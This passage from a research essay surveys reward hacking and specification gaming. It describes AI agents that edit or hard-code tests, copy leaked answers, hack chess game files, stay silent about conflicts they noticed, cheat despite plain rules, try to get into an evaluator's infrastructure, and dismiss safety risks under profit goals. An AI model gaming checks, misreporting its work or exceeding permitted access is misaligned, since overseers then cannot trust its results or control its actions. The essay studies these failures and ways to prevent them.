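In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. His simulator advanced time in small steps and made a slight error at each one. The errors hardly mattered at ordinary speeds but added up when something moved fast. Some of the swimming creatures twitched small body parts rapidly and gained enough free energy from the errors to reach impossible speeds. Creatures bred for jumping benefited from a bug in how the simulator handled collisions, which threw them into the air when two of their own body parts touched in a certain way. After these bugs were fixed, the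 creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem when evolving soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them out, and the push let them drift quickly across the floor. The researchers had to change the minimum robot size, the damping on contact with the ground, and the calculation of the time step.

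In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The score sensibly rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot. Evolution almost immediately produced controllers with nearly perfect scores. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero.

Nobody knew about these bugs beforehand. An engineer using Feldt's simulator would have had no reason to try such a force, so the simulator might have seemed reliable for years. A search that tries thousands of designs and keeps the best scorers can exploit a bug after hitting it once.

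### Tasks that nobody can do honestly

Some tasks for language-model agents have no honest solution, for example because a test contradicts the task description. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, created such tasks from two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench, which uses real bugs from open-source software, and LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. They changed the tests to contradict the descriptions. In one problem, the right answer to an example is 2, but the altered test requires 3. They instructed the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass had to come from an exploit.

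When one expected answer was wrong, so that passing required an exploit, GPT-5, now an old model, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems. Its exploits on SWE-bench ranged from editing the tests to writing code that treated the tested cases specially. On SWE-bench it worked across many files with several tools, while on LiveCodeBench it had a single file and no tools. The tasks also differed in difficulty, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. Either way, a rate of gaming measured in one environment can be very misleading about the same model in another.

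Impossible tasks can be especially harmful in training because exploits are the only behavior they can reward. Suppose a model attempts one eight times, and seven honest attempts score 0 while one exploit scores 1. An algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of 1/8 will reinforce the exploit with a weight of 7/8 and discourage each honest attempt with a weight of 1/8. If all eight attempts had been honest, every score would have equaled the average and the model would have learned nothing.

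### Tests that are wrong

Developers can accidentally produce impossible tasks when they build training tasks in bulk. The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains how this happens at the Chinese company Alibaba. Software takes a real code change from GitHub, separates the fix from its tests, and restores the code to its state before the change. The agent gets a description of the problem and has to write its own fix that passes the original tests.

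The people who wrote those tests did not write them to grade agents. Some of the task descriptions are only a few words long or refer to private discussions that the agent cannot read. Some tests check a feature unrelated to the description. Others require the exact wording of the original fix, including its spelling mistakes, so an agent that spells the word correctly will fail. In these cases, finding out what the test expects helps an agent pass more than programming skill does.

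The Qwen team built an AI judge that inspects each task and its tests. Measured against human labels, it was better at recognising whether a description was clear than whether the tests matched it. The best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was about 81 out of 100 for matching, while the scores for clarity were all above 90. Removing the tasks the judge rejected improved training results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third. The team also found many more faulty tasks among those that a model never solved, so a developer who assumes that unsolved tasks are just hard may keep faulty ones.

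### Tests that check part of the request

Correct tests can still leave out most of what someone wants. Lehman and colleagues describe a program called GenProg, which repairs software by evolution. When researchers used it to fix a faulty sorting program, their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's version always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

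The gap between what the tests check and what the user requested can be much larger when an agent writes a whole system. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 30 tasks, from a small program for reading data files to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent could see and run one set of tests, which mostly checked features separately. A second, hidden set checked the same features in combination, as a real user might use them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in one query. The written description already required these combinations, so the hidden tests added no new requirements.

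Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. One database passed all of its visible tests and 35% of its hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. Nearly all agents came close to a perfect visible score, but the gap tended to be larger on bigger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap across runs grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though the trend is loose, with an $R^2$ of 0.21.

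The most extreme case involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer. An agent produced a "compiler" that only stored the expected outputs for the visible tests. It passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the search discarded the real compiler because it kept the version with the higher visible score.

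Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together, and weaker models had larger gaps. This looks a lot like ordinary incompetence, since a programmer who tried hard to build a database but lacked the skill would leave the same kind of gap. The gap is therefore too broad a measure of reward hacking, but it does show how much bad work a set of tests can let through.

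In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) used a control that helps separate incompetence from gaming. They asked two coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table in a different programming framework. The agents had to deliver a reusable library, code that other programs can call. A set of 222 tests operated a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. Each agent did the task nine times, three in each of the conditions below. After each run, Ma and colleagues checked whether four parts of the table, such as sorting and resizing, worked through the library.

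| Access to the tests | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs with a part of the library unused or missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 148–189 | 0 of 6 |
| Could run them, with a warning not to treat them as the goal | 161–222 | 2 of 6 |
| Could run them, without the warning | 221–222 | 5 of 6 |

Without the tests, both agents built real but incomplete libraries. When they could run the tests, most runs scored almost perfectly, but the agents often put the working code in the demonstration page. In one GPT-5.5 run, disabling the library's resizing code left all 29 resizing tests passing, because the page had its own copy. Another run produced a single 1,758-line file and no library. The run that scored 161 never used the tests and built a real library.

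Lack of skill doesn't explain this well, since the same agents built working libraries when they had no tests to run. A misunderstanding is also unlikely, because the request said explicitly that the parts must be reusable, and one agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were valid and the agents could not see the test code. It still fits the broader idea of specification gaming, since the agents satisfied the part of the specification that produced a score and neglected the rest. The sample is small, with 18 runs on one task. The warning prevented this behavior in all three of Claude's runs but did not stop GPT-5.5.

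*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents shorter programming problems than SpecBench did, in an environment that was easy to exploit. Hidden tests improved detection only slightly, while an AI judge was very good at recognising clear cases. Hidden tests may have helped less than in SpecBench partly because a short program has fewer combinations of features for them to check.

### Answers within reach

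Many tasks reuse problems that somebody has already solved, and the agent may be able to find the solution. Copying it earns the same score as working it out and usually takes less effort. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes several cases. Agents working on SWE-bench tasks found information about later versions of the software in the code's history. On Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, NIST, the center's parent agency, identified three cases where GPT-5 solved a task with an answer from the internet, one where o3 did, and none for the other models. NIST also reports that models did about 15% worse when the company Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many benchmarks.

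More recent figures are higher. Rogero cites a June 2026 review by the software company Cursor, which used an AI model to examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at harder bug-fixing tasks. The review classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution.

Whether copying a published answer is a failure depends on who the agent is working for. Someone with a broken program may be glad if an agent finds a published fix, but a company that is testing or training the agent wants it to solve the problem itself. An agent being tested or trained might copy an answer in good faith because it thinks it is helping an ordinary user.

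An example from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. The grader's list of answers was in a neighbouring folder that the task description didn't mention, and o3 copied the list in two steps. Thaman counts this as an exploit, but nobody had told o3 not to use the folder, and a human analyst might have thought it was there to help. When Thaman made the folder unavailable, o3 searched the log itself.

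It is harder to believe that an agent is acting in good faith when it knows its result is invalid. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and tested seven agents. Judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs, and the agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Prompts about validity reduced the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

Agents may look for an existing solution even when the environment doesn't contain one. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 difficult tasks with no network access and no trace of later versions of the code. Nearly every model still searched for an existing solution, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui thinks models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Some of the searches may also have been innocent, because Gui's most serious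 category includes looking through installed packages, and one of the tasks was to fix a problem with package dependencies.

### No way to report failure

If a task is impossible, the most useful thing an agent can do is tell someone. But many graders score an honest report of failure the same as a failed attempt. Suppose a pass earns 1 and everything else earns 0. An exploit that works with probability $q$ earns $q$ on average, so it scores higher on average than an honest report whenever $q$ is above zero.

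The designer could give an honest report of failure a score of $s$, so that the exploit is worthwhile only if $q$ is greater than $s$. But then an agent whose chance of solving a task honestly is below $s$ does better by giving up, even on a task worth trying. Ideally, the designer would reward such a report only when the task was impossible, but that requires knowing which tasks are impossible.

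Zhong and colleagues tried a simpler approach that required no training. Models could ask for human help if they found an error in the task, and asking ended the attempt immediately. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's rate of gaming from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. It did relatively little harm to performance on ordinary tasks.

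The models had instructions to stop if a test was wrong, but the software around them kept reporting failed tests and asking for another attempt. On average, allowing several submissions raised gaming from 33% to 38% and honest performance from 80% to 83%. GPT-5 still broke its instructions, and a conscientious programmer would have kept objecting. But much of its gaming disappeared when the environment included a proper way to object, so not all of the original 54% reflects a fixed tendency to cheat.

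### Hardening the environment

One remedy is to close the routes that agents use. Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, which brought successful exploits on the impossible tasks close to zero. According to a footnote in *ImpossibleBench*, most of the remaining passes seemed to come from models writing code general enough to handle unexpected tests. Hiding the tests also made the models do worse on the ordinary tasks, because tests help programmers find mistakes. Letting models read but not edit the tests restored their performance on those tasks. Read-only access worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly gamed the tasks by editing tests, but it could not prevent models from writing code that treated the tested cases specially.

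Thaman tested hardening more broadly, with 13 models and tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Like many public benchmarks, the original environment kept the grading scripts and extra files close to the agent's work. One script checked only that a report contained the right kinds of numbers and that a file for a trained model existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, made up plausible numbers and supplied an empty file. The hardened version checked each step, protected the files used for grading, rejected badly formed answers and gave agents access to fewer files.

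These changes cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks the agents completed went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. So the agents could do about as well without most of the exploits. This is probably the best evidence that ordinary care in designing environments works.

Thaman also made the tasks harder without adding new ways to exploit them. The typical honest solution went from 12 steps to 23, and the exploit rate rose for every model, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had used no exploits on the standard tasks, reached 1.8% and 1.2%. Those two increases are too small to mean much individually, but the pattern across all 13 models is strong. An environment that seems secure on easy tasks may therefore not be secure when the honest solution takes more steps.

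### What happens after a patch

Lehman and colleagues describe two cases in which the first repair failed. In one, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever one mutated, he tested it separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves during it. When Ofria made the test look like their normal environment, they began using their speed-up only some of the time, so some of them passed. He finally succeeded by tracking how fast each line of organisms copied itself in its normal environment and deleting any that sped up.

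William Punch and a group of physicists used an algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model to forbid this. The algorithm then found another arrangement that broke a different law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Alibaba's Qwen team had the same problem when training a language model to fix bugs. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the team had already removed the usual traces of later fixes from each copy of the software, but as training went on, the agent found new ways to retrieve the published fixes, including over the network. Cutting off the network completely would have prevented this, but agents also need it to read documentation and install software. The team instead blocked commands that appeared to fetch the original project and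 told the agent why. After checking some of the attempts by hand, the team concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated the exploits.

A few months later, *The Verification Horizon* reported that such blocking was not enough. Even in cleaned-up environments, agents retrieved existing solutions in 4.3% of attempts, and 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall. Attempts that interfered with the tests or the grading software passed less often than average. The earlier repairs may have closed those routes, or agents may have tried them mainly on tasks they were already failing.

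The team therefore added a monitor that examined everything the agent did during training and reduced its reward for suspicious behaviour. Reviewers regularly looked for new exploits and added them to the monitor. The table gives average results on three sets of bug-fixing tasks, and each total is the sum of the two rows above it.

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
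| Passed without suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model solved many more tasks cleanly, although its total score was lower. A developer who looked only at the total would have chosen the other model. However, the monitor used in training also decided which attempts were clean. Any attempt that used an exploit the monitor didn't recognise would count as clean, so 0.6% is a minimum.

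### Can better engineering solve the problem?

One view is that this is ordinary engineering, since software has always had bugs and people find and fix them. Sims's creatures learned to swim properly, Thaman removed nearly nine-tenths of exploits with almost no downside, and a better grader can remove an incentive altogether. In the Qwen team's work on web pages, agents learned to write needlessly long code because judges that looked at code and screenshots gave it higher scores. The agents stopped doing this when the judge instead clicked through the finished page like a user.

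Closing unintended routes early may also keep a model from becoming good at exploiting them. *SWE-Master* (2026) blocked a model's access to existing fixes throughout training. When the developers later lifted the block, the model did slightly worse, apparently because it had never learned to use the exploits well. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that searched training environments for exploits. The developers fixed what it found and ran it again until it could not find a successful exploit in any environment.

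Others argue that nobody can close an open-ended environment completely. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward will remain effective as models improve, and Thaman expects hardening alone to bring diminishing returns. An agent that searches for exploits can only show that an environment is safe from agents about as capable as itself. Useful agents also need networks and tools, and Wang and Huang point out that the number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. Rogero concludes that preventing every form of cheating is usually not feasible.

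Better tests have limits too. Zhao and colleagues showed agents extra tests that combined several features. For one database task, the gap between visible and hidden results fell from 35 points to 9. For the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and for several other tasks it barely changed. Outside research, many users don't have good tests. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) notes that developers rarely write tests before they ask an AI tool for code, and that the tests come with the code instead. An agent that misunderstands the request can write tests with the same misunderstanding.

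The engineering view is right about known flaws in a fixed environment, and most of the flaws in these experiments were of that kind. It is less convincing for training, where a model improves and keeps searching. Thaman's residual rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 exploits in a million attempts, and training would reinforce any that scored better than the honest attempts beside them. Developers can keep this under control by inspecting attempts and repairing environments during training, as the Qwen team did, but they have to continue after the initial tests are finished.

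A model's intentions matter more for some flaws in an environment than for others. Clear rules are not enough for current models, as AISI found in its cybersecurity exercises. A model that was trying to help would leave a wrong test alone and report it. But if the tests covered only part of a request, it could still mistake passing them for success, as a sincere programmer could. And if it wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the tests, a search that keeps the highest-scoring program would still replace it with a list of stored answers.

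## Instructions that leave the intention unclear

According to Premise 3, good intentions do not close the gap, partly because an agent may misread what people want. This is plausible because people leave most of what they want out of their instructions. It is much harder to show that any particular exploit came from a misreading.

### The vase in the way

Lawyers and economists have studied the same difficulty in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract with a worker. Ideally, the contract would be complete, meaning that it would settle what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. In practice nobody can write such a contract. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. The parties cannot foresee everything,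 and drafting terms for unlikely events costs more than it is worth. A court cannot verify some of the things that matter. People also leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate when they know more.

Incomplete contracts work fairly well because people fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and then encounters a vase on its usual path. If the reward counts only boxes, the robot knocks the vase over. A person paid by the box would walk around it, even though the contract never mentioned vases, because the law and the worker's reputation and conscience all supply an implied term against breaking things.

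A fixed rule against breaking things would not achieve the same result. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, nobody would mind if the vase broke, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will make them worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict what a community would condemn in a given situation and count predicted condemnation against an action.

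Current language models have learned a great deal about such norms, but they still have to act on them. For some tasks, people disagree about which norms apply.

### Winning at chess

The best-known disagreement of this kind is about a chess experiment. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, 2025) gave language-model agents a computer terminal and the task "to win against a powerful chess engine". The engine, Stockfish, was much too strong for them. The agents entered moves through a script, but they could also change the files that stored the game.

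OpenAI's o3 tried to win at chess by means other than normal play in 88% of runs, and o1-preview did so in 36%. Some agents overwrote the position on the board. Others replaced their opponent with a weaker one, or ran a second copy of Stockfish to choose their moves. o3 never won by normal play. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no such attempts until the researchers added lines stressing that the engine was exceptionally strong.

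Palisade Research, the nonprofit that ran the experiment, says in *Help keep AI under human control* that agents "sometimes cheat at chess by hacking their environment". Critics objected to the word "cheat". Changing a game file is cheating in a tournament, but a programmer might do it to see how Stockfish handles a lost position. The researchers had not mentioned a tournament or a test of chess skill. They had told the agents to win and to take a look around, and had left the files editable. A person given the same task might take it for a lateral-thinking puzzle. One agent reasoned similarly, noting that "there are no explicit restrictions against modifying files".

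Defenders replied that people who ask for a game of chess nearly always expect its well-known rules to apply. They also pointed out that several other models received the same instructions and simply played. However, o1 and o3-mini, which never tried to hack the game, also had more trouble operating the environment, which weakens the second point.

Bondarenko and colleagues varied the prompt. Leaving out the word "powerful" made o3 less likely to hack the game but did not stop it. When they removed the suggestion to look around, o3 ran its own copy of the engine twice as often, so the suggestion probably didn't cause the hacking. If the people who set the task wanted a game of chess, this was specification gaming whatever the agent believed. But an agent's behavior under a single ambiguous prompt is poor evidence that it knew they would object.

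### "Your ability" and "your own reasoning"

Hoang's November 2026 experiment with GPT-6 Astra tested the ambiguity more directly. When the prompt referred to "your ability" and only a win would score, Astra used an engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answers. It won 19 games and drew one. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability.

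Hoang then linked the phrase to a short file that defined it as the capacity to do a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file did not mention engines or prohibit anything. Astra read it at the start of all five games, never used the engine, and lost every game. When the prompt said "your own reasoning" instead of "your ability" and there was no file, Astra used the engine in 1 of 10 games. When the file contained only the words "Your own knowledge", Astra used the engine in 3 of 10.

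Hoang found the shorter wordings by trying 41 versions three times each and then running the five most promising in ten new games. The new games guard against choosing a version that was merely lucky, but the samples are still small. A model that used the engine in a fifth of all games would have about an 11% chance of not using it in any of ten. Even so, the fall from 20 out of 20 is far too large to be luck.

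So Astra's behaviour depended heavily on how the prompt described the test. It is less clear whether Astra had misunderstood the first prompt. The definition called for relying on "your own mind", and a model that did not care about the test's purpose might also obey that instruction. Astra's silence about the engine is also some evidence against a misunderstanding, although an agent that thought engines were allowed might see nothing to report. Hoang concedes that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the model should choose its own moves.

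Brendan Long, in a reply to Hoang, argued that needing such exact wording is itself the danger. An experimenter can try every phrasing and see which one works, but someone using the model for a practical purpose has to know the right wording before asking. Hoang's first definition did work immediately, and the 41 versions were only an attempt to shorten it. But Hoang already knew what had gone wrong, while an ordinary user would have had to guess that "ability" needed defining.

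### When the rule is plain

Ambiguity is a much weaker explanation for gaming when someone has stated the rule. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that o3 cheated almost every time on one task from RE-Bench, its set of research-engineering problems. The task was to speed up a script that trains a model while keeping the final weights nearly the same. o3 could skip the training by copying the reference weights. METR tried several changes to the prompt, but *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports that none of them really helped.

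That replication was a one-week project for a BlueDot course. Its author suspected that o3 had not understood the task, and added a sentence saying that it could not just copy the reference model and had to train its own. o3 had cheated in 10 of 10 runs, and the added sentence did not change that. Neither did a much longer prompt with the same prohibition. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut the rate to 3 in 10. When the author rewrote the task as a friendly request from a colleague, o3 went back to cheating. The prohibition was hard to misread, but only the threat of a penalty had much effect. However, o3 is now an old model, and the runs were scored by an AI judge with little validation.

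In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) compared rules and threats on a larger scale. They gave 22 models a web search tool and 23 tasks from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. One prompt had no rule about cheating. Another told the models not to search for the solution or read the answer from the system's files. The most severe prompt listed the prohibited actions, said that the evaluation was monitored, and threatened automatic failure. The table gives the share of tasks on which a model attempted to cheat.

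| | No rule | Plain rule | List and threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2% | 8.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.4% | 69.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 17.4% | 17.4% | 17.4% |

Calling everything in the first column cheating is harsh, since the researchers had supplied a search tool and set no limits on it. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved much as a misinformed agent would. It nearly stopped cheating once it had the rule, and the number of tasks it solved without cheating rose from 8 to 20. Gemini 3 Flash attempted to cheat more than twice as often after being told not to, and stopped only under threat. The figures for individual models are noisy because each model had only 23 tasks, but on average more than half of the cheating continued under a plain rule, and vague instructions cannot explain that part. The severe prompt was both clearer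 and more threatening, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of clarity from the effect of threat.

In AISI's July 2026 study of cybersecurity exercises, every model sometimes attempted to cheat. AISI counted actions outside the scope of the task as cheating, as well as actions that the rules explicitly prohibited. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even those that acknowledged the action often described it as allowed. AISI thinks this may reflect genuine misunderstanding, but it could equally be an excuse, since a model that knew it had broken a rule might give the same answer.

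One of AISI's cases is hard to excuse. The institute had misconfigured an exercise, making it impossible to solve. The model wrote code, ran it on an outside internet service, and used it to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The limits are easier to mistake when an exercise asks a model to break into some computers, but few people would think that AISI's own systems were among the permitted targets.

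### Telling misunderstanding from disregard

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes two signs that an exploit was deliberate. The first is that some models acknowledge the rules of a game in their written reasoning and then dismiss the legitimate alternatives, which is good evidence of disregard. The second is that a model that has used an exploit once almost always uses it again. This repetition only rules out an accident, because an agent that believed the exploit was allowed would also repeat it.

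An agent's behaviour after it notices a conflict is more informative. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* used coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. The researchers had said that they would accept the work when all the tests passed. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of episodes, a Qwen model in 69%, and a DeepSeek model in 65%. The three models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of episodes but clearly disclosed it in only 27%.

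These agents may have been unsure which requirement came first, since one sentence about priority ended the cheating. It is much harder to find an innocent reason for their silence, because a conscientious programmer might guess wrong about which requirement the client cared about but would mention the problem. Two Claude models in the same experiment never cheated.

A note that a human auditor would review every change had no reliable effect, so fear of being caught does not explain the results well either. The models' stated attitudes also predicted little. GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut when given dilemmas about work, but it then cheated more than the other four models in the main experiment.

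*BAITBENCH* reports a similar mixture. Its judges classified 681 runs as reward hacking. In 291 of these, agents identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy, which could include sincere mistakes about what counts as a good result. In another 113, agents questioned whether the method was valid, so they had at least noticed the problem even if they still submitted the result.

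A better experiment would first ask the model, in a setting where it has nothing to gain, whether the user would object to the exploit. It would then state the user's intention without any threat and check whether the agent reports what it did. An agent that disregarded the intention would predict the objection, use the exploit anyway and hide it. An agent that had misunderstood would predict no objection, report the exploit openly, and stop using it once told the intention. Many cases will fall between these two, and judges will disagree about them. When Gabor and colleagues used GPT-5 to detect exploits, all the cases it missed and most of its false alarms were ambiguous.

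### Goals stated too broadly

Companies also give AI systems standing goals that apply to every task. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (Eric So, 2026) tested how a profit goal affected eight models in 3,600 trials. Each model played a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products and read a document with an ambiguous warning sign. In one document, workplace injuries had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator offered reassurance that the total was still below a reporting threshold.

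Some prompts included a paragraph that made maximising the company's profitability the primary objective and warned against both raising routine matters and missing serious risks. Adding this paragraph increased the share of answers that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points, and recommendations to inform the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models acknowledged the risk in their reasoning in more than 99% of cases with or without the paragraph. With it, they used financial arguments to dismiss the risk in 36.1% of cases, compared with 24.2% without it.

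The effect varied widely by model. The profit goal increased dismissals by about 21 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and had no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini fell to about 3 points when the model reasoned for longer, as one would expect if it had been reading the goal carelessly.

One objection is that the models were following instructions. A company that asks for profit may well want fewer alarms, and the documents were borderline cases on which competent reviewers could disagree. In reply, So argues that companies would not endorse the result, and that an equally forceful safety goal produced almost no shift. But a model that already gives safety a lot of weight has less reason to change when told to, so the second point is not decisive. Either view is harder to fit with the result of a four-model version of the experiment, in which the goal of exercising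 "sound business judgment" increased dismissals by 7.2 points, nearly as much as the profit goal did. The models may have been responding to a businesslike tone as much as to the pursuit of profit.

People sometimes give an AI a broad goal to avoid saying exactly what they want. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* describes 13 experiments, published in Nature, in which participants could earn more by lying. In one game, they rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. When people reported the roll themselves, about 5% were dishonest. When they delegated the report to an algorithm by giving it a goal oriented towards profit or honesty, dishonesty rose to 88%. One participant told the AI to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

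An AI that took this as a hint to cheat might have read the participant correctly. Intent alignment doesn't protect against cheating here, because the participant is the one giving the task. The broad goal also creates a problem for honest users, because the agent can't tell from the wording whether a manager who asks for maximum profit assumes it will be honest or hopes it won't be.

The most effective safeguard in these experiments was a specific prohibition, such as a ban on misreporting income under any circumstances. General reminders about fairness and integrity did much less. As with contracts, somebody has to think of each prohibition in advance. Nils Köbis, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that asking every user to do this for every possible misuse would not scale.

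### An objective as evidence

Another approach is to change how the agent treats its objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a robot should treat the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice, an engineer, builds a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She writes a reward that works well on test maps with grass and dirt, but the robot then encounters lava, which she never considered.

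The method assumes that Alice probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. If $w$ stands for what she might truly want, $\tilde w$ for the reward she wrote and $\tilde M$ for her test environment, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta \cdot V_w(\tilde w, \tilde M)\big).$$

Here $V_w(\tilde w, \tilde M)$ is how good the behaviour produced by $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$ would be if Alice truly wanted $w$, and $\beta$ measures how skilled the robot assumes Alice is at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate a probability for each thing she might want.

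The robot can infer a lot about Alice's attitude to grass from her reward, because she would have written a different one if she felt differently about grass. But it remains as uncertain about her attitude to lava as it was at the start. Her maps had no lava, so she would have been just as likely to write this reward if she hated lava as if she didn't mind it.

Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose reaching the target is worth 20 and each step costs 1. A direct route takes 5 steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour around the lava takes 9. The robot considers it equally likely that lava is worth −100, 0 or +100 to Alice.

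| Value of lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −85 | 11 |
| 0 | 15 | 11 |
| +100 | 115 | 11 |
| Average | 15 | 11 |

A robot that maximises the average still drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. In their simulations, this reliably kept the robot out of the lava when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. The task was harder when the robot relied on a classifier that had not been trained on lava, because the classifier could label a lava square as the target.

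The method also helped with a simple kind of reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about the terrain during training but disagreed in the test, and Alice's reward depended on only one of them. The robot inferred that she might equally have meant to use the other, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised.

Caution has a drawback, as the bottom of the table shows. The robot avoids the unfamiliar square even if it is a pot of gold. An agent that avoids everything its designer did not foresee will be of little use for work that nobody has done before. The method also depends on knowing which situations the designer had in mind, and on having a goal close to the true one among those it considers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the true reward need not be among the options the designer chose from. The model of Alice's mistakes is also simple and does not allow for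 systematic bias.

A language model can apply the same idea without the mathematics. Someone who writes that they will accept the work when all tests pass is probably picturing tests that agree with the specification. The instruction is good evidence of what they want in that situation, but poor evidence of what they want when a test is wrong. Likewise, someone who sets a test of chess ability has probably pictured the model choosing its own moves.

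### The cost of asking

An agent that is unsure whether it has found lava or gold can ask, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such questions to be the key to using the robot's uncertainty well. If a misreading would cost $L$, the agent thinks it has probability $p$, and a question that settles the matter costs $c$, then asking is worthwhile when

$$pL > c.$$

Suppose a misreading wastes an hour and a question takes a minute of the client's time. The agent should ask whenever it sees more than a 1 in 60 chance of being wrong. If it makes 200 decisions in a day with a 2% chance of error in each, it will ask 200 questions. Answering them takes the client three hours and twenty minutes and saves four hours on average, so the client gains little from delegating. Interruptions also disrupt the client's work for longer than the minutes spent answering, and a client who receives 200 questions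 may stop reading them. Sometimes nobody is available to ask, as in the friendly version of the METR task, where the imaginary colleague had gone to lunch.

An agent's willingness to ask for human input can also become a proxy for alignment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider using it this way because a misaligned agent has more to lose from being corrected. But they note that an agent could exploit a simple count of questions by asking often about matters on which it already agrees with people and acting without asking on the others.

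For a well-meaning agent, the main limitation is that $p$ is its own estimate. The cleaner who is certain that a buyer is about to visit sees no reason to ask about the cupboard. If the agent stated its understanding of the job before starting, including the parts that seemed obvious, the client could correct a mistake that the agent did not know it was making. The client would, however, have to read a short message before every job.

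## What alignment training changes and what it leaves

An agent will ask what a client wants only if it cares about the answer. Developers use alignment training to make models care, but under premise 3 this training may not generalize to the task. Such a failure is not evidence about agents that mean well, but it matters for any model that developers have judged only by its test results.

### Two kinds of training, one set of weights

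Task training and alignment training adjust the same weights. They can pull in opposite directions:

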